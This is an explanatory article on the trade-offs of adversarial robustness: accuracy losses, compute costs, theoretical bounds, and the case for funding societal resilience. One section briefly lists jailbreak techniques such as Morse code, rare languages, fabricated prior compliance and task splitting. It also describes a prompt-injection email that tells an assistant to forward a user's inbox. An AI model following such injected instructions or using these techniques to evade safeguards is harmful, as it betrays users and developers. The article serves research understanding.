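# The cost of making AI models robust to attack, and the case for spending on societal resilience instead

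## What robustness, performance and resilience mean, and how they are measured

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps behaving as intended on inputs that an attacker has chosen. Failures of robustness first became familiar in spam filters. In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that an attacker could use one learning filter to find words that, when added to a junk email, would get it past another learning filter. Ten years later researchers found the same weakness in deep neural networks that classify images, and it has since appeared in the language models behind chatbots and software agents.

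Making a model robust takes effort, and it can also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, worse at reasoning, slower to run, or more likely to refuse honest questions that resemble dishonest ones. One argument is that, past some point, money does more good when spent on measures that help society withstand misuse of any model. Whether this is right depends on several quantities that researchers measure in quite different ways.

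### An altered image and the budget behind it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a pattern of noise too faint for a person to see, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

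To make the noise, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the network's error. They then moved each number by 0.007 in that direction, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Their explanation for why such small changes are enough is that the effects add up. A simple linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the products. If the image has *n* numbers, the weights have average size *m*, and every change of size ε pushes the sum the same way, the sum shifts by ε × *m* × *n*. A colour image 224 pixels square holds about 150,000 numbers, so changes of 0.007 shift the sum by roughly a thousand times the average weight. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

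The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to an input that a test allows the attacker to make. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. The limit usually applies to each pixel value separately. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public league table of robust classifiers, sets it at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and at 4/255 for the photographs of ImageNet. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the range from black to white.

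Researchers chose these values so that the correct label would stay correct after the change, and it usually does. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small study with human viewers that roughly a tenth of the attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted their original label. A cap on pixel changes also leaves out much that a real attacker could do, such as rotating the picture or shifting its colours. Croce and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

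### Standard accuracy and robust accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after an attacker has altered them within the budget. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attacker finds alterations within the budget that make it mislabel 30 of those 90. Its standard accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker can also leave an image unaltered.

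By the strict definition, a robust model answers correctly under every allowed change, and nobody can try them all. Calculating robustness exactly is intractable in general, even for some very small networks. Testers therefore attack the model and count how often they succeed. A better attack might have worked where theirs failed, so the published robustness figure is an upper bound on the true one.

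*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how loose that bound can be. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, then attacked it at ε = 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. The attacker's access also mattered. When the researchers computed the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy of the network, the original still classified 64.2% of the images correctly. RobustBench keeps its entries comparable by running the same four attacks on every model and giving the attacker full knowledge of the model. It lists a lower figure whenever somebody finds a stronger attack.

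### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it, so that it learns to resist. Mądry and colleagues wrote the task as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label. The network's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The change to the image is δ, and *S* is the set of changes the budget allows. The loss, *L*, measures how wrong the network's output is.

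In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change to a single image that makes the loss as large as possible. The developer solves the outer minimum by choosing the parameters that make the loss as small as possible on average (written 𝔼) when every image has been changed in this way. Without the maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

In practice, a program alternates between the two halves. It takes a batch of images, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change beyond the allowed limit, and repeats these two steps several times. Then it updates the model's parameters using the altered images, as it would with normal training data.

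Adding random noise to training images would take much less computation than attacking them, but it hardly protects a network. Goodfellow and colleagues tested both methods on handwritten digits. A network without protection misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training on digits with random noise left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%.

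If the developer can solve the formula, the model will resist every change in *S*. It may not resist changes outside *S*, which becomes a problem when the input is text.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and refusals

Researchers have no agreed ε for language. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an attacker who types into a chatbot need not start from an existing sentence. Someone attacking an image classifier wants a wrong label, while someone attacking a language model usually wants help that the developer meant to withhold, or control over what the model does for somebody else. According to the summary in the OECD's policy catalogue, the US standards institute NIST makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of attacks, listing evasion under predictive AI, and prompt injection and misuse under generative AI.

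A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A safeguard is any measure by the developer, inside the model or around it, that keeps the model from giving harmful help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several jailbreak techniques that have worked. The attacker may write the request in Morse code or in a language that was rare in the training data, open with made-up exchanges in which the model has already complied, or split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions spread over separate conversations. Many current models resist most of these techniques, but new techniques keep appearing. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works once.

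In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the instructions make the model act against its user's wishes. For example, an innocent user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's emails, and one of them might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

Developers use adversarial training here too, constructing attacks and training the model to handle them properly. But finding the worst-case attack, the inner maximum, now means searching all possible text, and developers can train only against the failures they have found. Bengio and colleagues describe the outcome as a game of cat and mouse.

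The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get past a safeguard. Like robust accuracy, it depends on how hard the testers tried, and on what they count as an attempt. The prompt-injection figures that Bengio and colleagues collected from developers show whether an attack succeeded within ten tries. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 40% of the time, so the same safeguard could be reported as having an attack success rate of either 5% or 40%.

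An attack success rate also means little by itself, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero. Testers need the false refusal rate as well, the share of legitimate requests that the model turns down. Even people find it hard to tell legitimate requests from harmful ones. A health official and somebody planning an attack might ask identically worded questions about the weak points of a country's defences against biological attack.

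### Four costs under the name of performance

When researchers write that robustness reduces "performance", they may mean any of four things. The oldest is standard accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network trained in the ordinary way.

With language models, the worry is more often that safety training will weaken reasoning. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same mathematics, science or programming problems before and after the training. They use the term "safety tax" for the loss of general ability that the training causes.

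Defenses also require extra computation, at different times depending on the method. Adversarial training adds it only during training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as a regular one. A filter that screens a language model's inputs and outputs adds computation to every request for as long as the product runs.

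The system also refuses some legitimate requests. These refusals affect particular people, such as security researchers and biologists, whose ordinary work looks like misuse. The effect on these people can be large even when an average over all users barely changes.

A defence can increase some of these four drawbacks without increasing the others. An output filter adds computation and false refusals but doesn't change the model's reasoning. Adversarial training of an image classifier lowers accuracy and lengthens training, but a network of the same size takes no more computation to run afterwards. A finding that a method is "cheap" is therefore incomplete unless readers know which drawbacks the researchers measured.

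### Societal resilience and marginal return

Societal resilience is the ability of society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harms, whichever model they come from. Bengio and colleagues give examples for each stage. Against an engineered disease, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, health services can detect outbreaks early and trace contacts, and governments can stockpile vaccines and strengthen international rules. Against a cyberattack, organizations can require a second login step, divide their networks into separate compartments, keep offline backups and report incidents.

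None of these measures depends on what a model refuses to do. That matters most with open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues present resilience as a layer on top of safeguards, so the claim that it should be funded instead of them goes further than they do.

An economist would compare spending on robustness and resilience by marginal return, which is how much the next unit of spending reduces expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Returns diminish when each further unit of spending reduces expected harm by less than the one before. Marginal risk is a separate concept, meaning the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

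### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue for shifting money from robustness to resilience usually make three claims: making a model more robust reduces its performance, spending on robustness has diminishing returns, and the next dollar would be better spent on resilience. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, nor the third from the second.

Testing whether robustness reduces performance requires comparing a protected model with an unprotected one on ordinary inputs. It does not always do so. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Where robustness does reduce performance, the loss could be steady, with every ten points of robustness lowering accuracy by two points, for example. Returns would then not diminish. A safeguard could also leave performance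 unchanged and still bring diminishing returns, because attackers who meet it move to another model.

Showing diminishing returns requires measuring harm at several levels of spending. Most of the available curves measure something easier to measure than harm. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, will rise slowly and level off near 90% however much computing power developers add. This is a diminishing return in robust accuracy, but misclassifying these images harms nobody. Estimating expected harm from robust accuracy also requires knowing who attacks, what they want, and what other means they could use.

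Even a proven decline would leave the third claim open. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first million dollars spent on safeguards prevents $10 million of expected harm, the second prevents $6 million and the third $3 million. If the best resilience project prevents $2 million of harm per million spent, all three million dollars should still go to safeguards. If it prevents $5 million, the third million should go to resilience. The decision depends on the return to resilience, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against harms from AI.

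## When theory says robustness must cost accuracy, and when it does not

On some data, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for an artificial task they designed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Other researchers have since built tasks where robustness reduces accuracy for other reasons, such as too little training data or too simple a model, and where more data or a more complex model would remove the loss. The loss of accuracy on real images is permanent if they resemble the first kind of task, but it should shrink as data and models grow if they resemble the others.

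### A task on which no classifier can have both

Each example has a label, *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier has to predict the label from *d* + 1 numbers, called features. The first feature equals the label with probability *p* and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other *d* features is a weak clue, drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η when the label is +1 and on −η when it is −1.

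With *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and η = 3/√*d* = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean 0.03 from zero, on the side of the correct label, and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only if it lands more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses this sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

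If an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, they can subtract 0.06 from each weak feature when the label is +1. This moves the centre of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, where it would be if the label were −1, so the classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

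Combining the two kinds of feature more cleverly does not help. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker who can change each feature by 2η or more. For a standard accuracy of 99%, δ is 0.01 and the limit is 0.95/0.05 × 0.01 = 0.19, or 19%. Tsipras and colleagues give the same figure, and a limit of 76% for a standard accuracy of 96%.

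The proof uses examples where the strong feature and the weak features point to different labels. Without an attack, they disagree only on the 5% of examples where the strong feature is wrong. The attack makes the weak features look as if they came from the wrong label, so they now disagree with the strong feature on the 95% of examples where it is right. A disagreement looks the same with or without an attack, so the classifier has to treat both cases alike. To be wrong on at most 1% of unaltered examples, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of disagreements. Under attack, the classifier gets a disagreement right only by following the strong feature, so it is right on at most a fifth of 95% of examples, which is 19%. If it made some of its allowed errors on examples where the features agree, its accuracy under attack would be even lower.

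The trade is a good one for a developer who expects attacks, because lowering standard accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the limit on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%. The returns do not diminish, since each point of standard accuracy given up raises the limit by 19 points. A classifier can come close to this limit by choosing at random between the two rules. If it uses the average for 82% of examples and the strong feature for the rest, its standard accuracy is 99% and its robust accuracy is 17%.

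Ordinary training does not find the robust solution. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for support vector machines, a common type of linear classifier, when η is slightly larger, at 4/√*d*, and *p* is at most 0.975. Ordinary training then produces standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training stops the classifier from using the weak features, which makes both accuracies equal to *p*.

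The researchers then trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, to see whether the same holds for real data. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. When they trained classifiers in the ordinary way on only the most informative pixels and then added less informative ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

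### When more data would remove the loss

More data would not help in the task above, because the bound applies even to a classifier that uses the exact probabilities. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubted that such a bound applies to images. Researchers usually allow the attacker only changes that people cannot see, so a person labels both versions of an image the same way. A classifier that is both robust and accurate must therefore exist.

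Tsipras and colleagues had already considered this argument. They pointed out that people score lower than the best networks on some image tests, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. The argument's premise is also only roughly true of CIFAR-10, where Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images no longer matched their labels.

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may fail to find it. Raghunathan and colleagues showed how with a three-dimensional example. The model multiplies three input numbers by three weights and adds the products. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with the value 1. This fixes the third weight at 1 but leaves the other two undetermined. When many solutions fit, the training method selects the one with the smallest weights, which here is (0, 0, 1).

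Adding a second example, the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct value of 1, requires the first two weights to add up to 1. The smallest choice is one half each, which moves the first weight closer to its true value and the second away from its true value. If the first input number has an average square of 1, the second has an average square of 10, and the two vary independently around zero, the average squared error rises from 1 to 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5², or 2.75, even though the added example is correctly labelled.

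Adversarial training adds altered copies of the training images, which can make the model less accurate on unaltered images. The copies force the model to fit fine local detail, and the training method then fills in badly whatever the data leave undetermined. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues proved exactly when adding such copies raises the error on unaltered inputs. The error cannot rise if the training examples and their altered copies together cover every direction in which inputs can vary, because the data then fully determine the model.

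The repair uses unlabelled images because they are much cheaper than labelled ones. In robust self-training, a method that several groups had proposed in 2019, the developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled images and uses it to label a large unlabelled collection. The developer then trains a new model to resist attack on both collections. The new model learns to match the first model's predictions on ordinary inputs, and the unlabelled collection shows which directions matter most for those inputs.

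In the three-number example, this means choosing, from the weights that fit both training examples, the ones whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. The first two weights become 10/11 and 1/11, and the average squared error falls to about 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in linear regression without noise, the method never raises the standard error and lowers the robust error to match it. Their proof assumes an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs.

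With real images, extra unlabelled data removed only part of the loss in standard accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and attacked the networks with the usual budget of 8/255. Robust self-training reached a standard accuracy of 91.8% and a robust accuracy of 58.5%, compared with the 87.3% and 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reached without the extra images. An ordinary network trained without them had a standard accuracy of 95.2%, so the loss shrank from 7.9 points to 3.4. But an ordinary network trained with the same extra images reached 96.4%, which was still 4.6 points above the robust network.

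The loss in accuracy also depended on what the attacker could do. When the attacker could rotate and shift the pictures instead of changing each pixel value, robust training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%.

The two groups disagree about how the loss of accuracy changes with the amount of labelled data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could help accuracy when training images were few, most clearly with handwritten digits, but began to hurt as they added more. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss shrank with more labelled images, and took this as a sign that it might vanish with unlimited data. Both could be right if the loss first grows and then shrinks as data is added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues, also from 2020, that finds this pattern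 for a weak attacker, with the loss eventually shrinking to nothing. If the attacker is strong enough to change the true label, the loss remains however much data there is.

A shortage of data can also limit robust accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two classes whose examples scatter in a bell curve around opposite centres. They set the scatter so that one training example is enough for good standard accuracy, but robust accuracy needs many more. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), it needs on the order of √*d* examples, where *d* is the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, which makes √*d* about 55.

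A classifier that learns from one example copies that example's random noise into its weights. The noise does little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit it by changing every feature slightly, so that the small changes add up, as with the altered panda. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise and the attacker's advantage. With unlimited data the classifier can be both robust and accurate, so the cost of robustness here is collecting more examples.

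### When a larger model would remove the loss

A developer with plenty of data might still be using too simple a model. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) described a task on which every linear classifier satisfies

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive constant γ. As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%. Unlike the bound of Tsipras and colleagues, this one applies only to simple classifiers. A more complex classifier can do well on both measures, so Nakkiran blamed the loss on the restriction to simple models. Raghunathan and colleagues thought that this could not be the whole explanation for deep networks, which are flexible enough to memorize images with random labels.

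Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimated how much larger a robust model has to be. They measured robustness by smoothness, using the Lipschitz constant. A function has a Lipschitz constant of *L* if its output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input. With a low constant, an attacker has to change the input more to change the label. If the output has to fall by 1 before the label changes, and *L* is 2, the attacker must move the input by at least 0.5.

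A model needs roughly one parameter per training example to fit every example exactly. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about *d* times as many, where *d* is the number of values in each example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would take roughly 150 million parameters, ignoring the constants in the theorem. The figure would be lower if natural images vary in fewer independent ways than they have pixel values.

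The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model's weights are not enormous, and that the data satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry, a property of bell-curve data in many dimensions, means that any smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption and allowed any data within a bounded region. The requirement they obtained is weaker and no longer includes the factor of *d*.

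Wu and colleagues also found that a larger model cannot help once a bounded region contains enough noisy examples. Neighbours with different labels then lie so close together that any function fitting them all must be steep. Their lower bound on the function's Lipschitz constant, which measures its maximum steepness, grows like *n*^(1/*d*), where *n* is the number of examples and *d* the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, *n*^(1/*d*) is only about 1.004, so the bound matters only when *n* is extremely large relative to *d*.

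These results concern how smoothly a model fits its training examples, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) resolves part of it, proving that if a sufficiently smooth model fits its training data more closely than the label noise should allow, its error under attack must be higher on new data than on the training data. Extra parameters may therefore be necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

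If a network's size is the obstacle, a developer can make the model robust and keep its accuracy by paying for a larger network. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, no network of any size could be both robust and highly accurate.

### How far apart real classes lie

A classifier can be both robust and accurate if the classes are far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues (2020) call classes *r*-separated if any two points from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. If an attacker moves a point by less than *r*, it is still more than *r* from every point of any other class, so a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class gets every example right, attacked or not. Yang and colleagues proved that a reasonably smooth function can represent this classifier.

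They then examined real image collections and found the classes far enough apart, compared with the changes an attacker is usually allowed to make, that a classifier could be both robust and accurate. If so, the accuracy that networks lose in practice comes from how people train them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and it stresses the amount of training data.

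Measuring the distances between sampled images cannot settle this, however. If a researcher drew 50,000 examples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has 10,000 weak features, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The attacker can change each feature by only 0.06, so the researcher would conclude that the classes were very well separated. Yet the theorem rules out a classifier that is both robust and highly accurate on this task. The classes overlap, but in so many dimensions that 50,000 points are far too few to show it.

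A nearest-class rule built from those 50,000 examples would resist attack on them but could still do badly on new ones. The evidence from real images is therefore weaker than the theorem about separated classes. It shows that a robust classifier can fit the images in the collection, but not whether one exists for all the images the collection represents.

### Two theorems from October 2026

Researchers have recently tried to determine how much accuracy a model loses by becoming robust, and whether it can learn robustness once and reuse it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared two classifiers that each divide a space of inputs into two classes. The first is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class at every point and so has the highest possible standard accuracy. The second makes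 the fewest errors under attack. Their measure, geometric accuracy, is based on the greatest distance by which the two classifiers' regions for the same class differ within a bounded part of the space.

The mismatch can be bounded if the classifier can have a boundary of any shape, the probabilities of both classes vary continuously, and one class's advantage over the other grows near the boundary at least in proportion to the distance from it. The mismatch is then at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the attacker's budget, if the Bayes classifier's boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth. Cutting the budget to a hundredth would thus cut the bound to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second.

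Morris and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpart to the earlier impossibility results, which they describe as applying to linear classifiers. That is true of Nakkiran's inequality, but the bound of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier. The new theorem does not contradict that bound, because it requires probabilities that vary continuously, and the strong feature in the task behind that bound takes only two values.

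A small geometric mismatch can also greatly reduce accuracy if many examples lie near the boundary. In the older task, a shift of 0.06 per feature moves nearly every example across the averaging classifier's boundary. The constants in the new theorem depend on the data distribution and usually grow with the number of dimensions.

The same limits hold with high probability for finite data if the sample is large enough. The number of examples required grows like (1/ε)^(*Cd*), where *d* is the number of dimensions and *C* is between 1.5 and 3. With *d* = 10, ε = 0.1 and *C* = 2, that is about 10²⁰ examples. Images have thousands of dimensions, so the finite-data result gives no practical guarantee for them unless they have a much simpler structure that the theorem does not take into account.

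*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified version, with linear attention, of the transformer networks behind current language models. The model classifies one new item using labelled examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. In every task, the two classes are bell curves around opposite centres. All tasks share the same average and pattern of variation, apart from a random rotation. The attacker can alter only the new item, and by less than it would take to move a class centre to zero.

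Kumano proved that if the transformer has enough layers for the complexity of the data, then after adversarial training on many tasks, its robust error on new tasks approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve. The gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T* + 1/*N*, up to a constant factor, where *T* is the number of training tasks and *N* is the number of labelled examples in the input. After ordinary training, a gap remains even with unlimited data, except in the simplest version of the problem.

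When features vary independently and there is no attack, the best classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance. Under attack, the best classifier adds a constant, τ, to every variance before dividing. If one feature has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, the ordinary weights are 1 and 10. With τ = 1, the right value for an attacker who can move the input a total distance of about 0.51, the weights are 0.5 and about 0.1.

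The ordinary classifier in this example is right 92% of the time without an attack and 1% of the time under one. The robust classifier is right 85% of the time without an attack and 69% of the time under one. It has given up a reliable but small signal that the attacker could easily overwhelm, much as the robust classifier does in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

Kumano proved that the loss of standard accuracy persists in this family of tasks even with unlimited training tasks and examples. To reach the same excess error, robust prediction also needs a number of labelled examples in the input proportional to √*d*, while ordinary prediction needs only one. This matches the older result on training data.

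In a test of transformers with the usual form of attention on pairs of image classes from Caltech-256, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% and raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%. Kumano notes that nobody has shown whether the approach works at the scale of modern pretraining. The theorem is about a transformer classifying altered inputs, so it does not cover jailbreaks.

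### From a constructed task to a real model

The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed disproves the claim that enough data or a large enough model always makes robustness possible without losing accuracy. Nor is it true that robustness always reduces accuracy, since any task with well-separated classes is a counterexample. To learn which kind of task real images resemble, researchers need evidence about the images.

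The size of the loss also depends on numbers that nobody knows for real images. If the strong feature in the first task were right 99% of the time instead of 95%, a classifier could have 99% accuracy both with and without an attack. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.015 instead of 0.06, the averaging classifier would still be right about 93% of the time under attack. Real images have no single strong feature whose reliability researchers could measure, and researchers set the limit on the attacker's changes by convention.

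Several of these theories predict that adversarially trained networks will lose accuracy, so observing the drop does not identify its cause. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that one observed phenomenon may fit several incompatible idealized models. Experiments that change one suspected cause at a time are more informative. If the drop shrinks when developers add data but keep the network the same, a shortage of data was part of the problem. The partial success of robust self-training on CIFAR-10 is evidence of this kind. The remaining 4.6-point drop could reflect an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy, too small a network, or too few unlabelled images.

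The theorems apply much less directly to language models. Each assumes a fixed set of changes the attacker can make, usually those within some distance of the original input, and researchers have no agreed way to set such a limit for text. The theorems also concern wrong labels or numerical errors, while a successful jailbreak may produce an entirely accurate answer. A proof that an image classifier must lose accuracy to become robust therefore does not imply that a language model must lose reasoning ability to refuse harmful requests.

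## What robustness costs image classifiers in accuracy and compute

The most thorough measurements of how robustness affects accuracy and compute use CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on this test rose from 44% to 74%. Researchers achieved this with more training images, larger networks and more computation. The standard accuracy of the record-holding networks also rose, so robustness did not improve simply by sacrificing it. According to the best available forecasts, each further increase in computation will improve robust accuracy by less.

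### A weight that trades one accuracy for the other

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's robust error, which is its error rate under attack, into standard error and boundary error. Standard error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong before anyone alters them. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary, where its answer switches from one class to another, that an attacker can push them across.

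"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example that uses a line from 0 to 1, cut into stripes of width ε. The correct label alternates from stripe to stripe, starting with negative. An attacker who can move a point by up to ε can push any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that follows the stripes therefore has an error rate of 0% without an attack and 100% under attack. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere has an error rate of 50% in both cases, because no attack can change its answer.

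Suppose a developer picks whichever of the two classifiers has the lower total of standard error plus β times boundary error. The total is β for the accurate classifier and one half for the robust one, so the developer picks the accurate classifier if β is below one half and the robust one if β is above it.

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this idea, replaces the two error counts with smooth measures, because a small change in a network's parameters usually leaves a count of errors unchanged and gives the training program nothing to follow. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, write the objective as

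$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,L(f(x),\,y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The network *f* turns an image into a probability for each class. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much the probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the unaltered one, and is zero when they are the same. This term does not contain the correct label, so it rewards the network for giving similar probabilities for both images, whether or not its answer is right.

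For example, suppose two networks classify an image that has two possible classes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 90%, which an attacker can reduce to 40%. The second gives it 70%, which an attacker can reduce only to 65%. The ordinary loss is 0.11 for the first network and 0.36 for the second. The divergence is 0.55 for the first and 0.006 for the second. With β = 5, the totals are 2.86 and 0.38, so training favours the second network. It would favour the first only if β were below about 0.46.

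Raising β therefore tends to raise robust accuracy and lower standard accuracy, until the network gives nearly the same answer for every input. The 2019 paper has a parameter λ inside the second term, and a small λ acts like a large β. Zhang and colleagues note that in the striped example, the method approaches the accurate classifier as λ goes to infinity and the all-positive classifier as λ goes to zero.

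The exchange rate in practice depends on what else the developers do. In the league table kept by RobustBench, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 has a standard accuracy of 87.1% and a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The TRADES network, which has the same architecture, has 84.9% and 53.1%. It gained nine points of robust accuracy for about two points of standard accuracy. (Zhang and colleagues had reported robust accuracy of about 57%, which fell when testers used stronger attacks.)

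A newer comparison is less favourable to TRADES. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained networks of the same size with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, then tested them with the four attacks that RobustBench uses. Ordinary adversarial training gave a standard accuracy of 87.5% and a robust accuracy of 51.0%. TRADES gave 85.4% and 51.9%, so it lost about two points of standard accuracy and gained about one point of robust accuracy. One likely reason for the small gain is that Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network that had resisted attack best during training, a precaution that has improved ordinary adversarial training a good deal since the earlier comparison.

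### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

Changing β raises one kind of accuracy and lowers the other. Over the years, researchers have also improved the trade-off itself, mostly by training on more images. The first five rows below come from RobustBench as it stood at the end of 2020, and the last two from Bartoldson and colleagues.

| Network | Year | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
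| Ordinary training, for comparison | – | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Training with extra unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Leading entry at the end of 2020 | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 79-million-parameter network | 2024 | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| 366-million-parameter network | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Between the last 2020 entry and the 2024 ones, other groups had raised the record to 70.7% and then 71.1%.

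Training on extra images improved both standard and robust accuracy. The leading 2020 entry used them, and RobustBench also lists a network of the same architecture and date, trained without them, that reached only 85.3% standard accuracy and 57.1% robust accuracy. By 2024 researchers were generating the extra images instead of collecting them. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, drawn from about 300 million different synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

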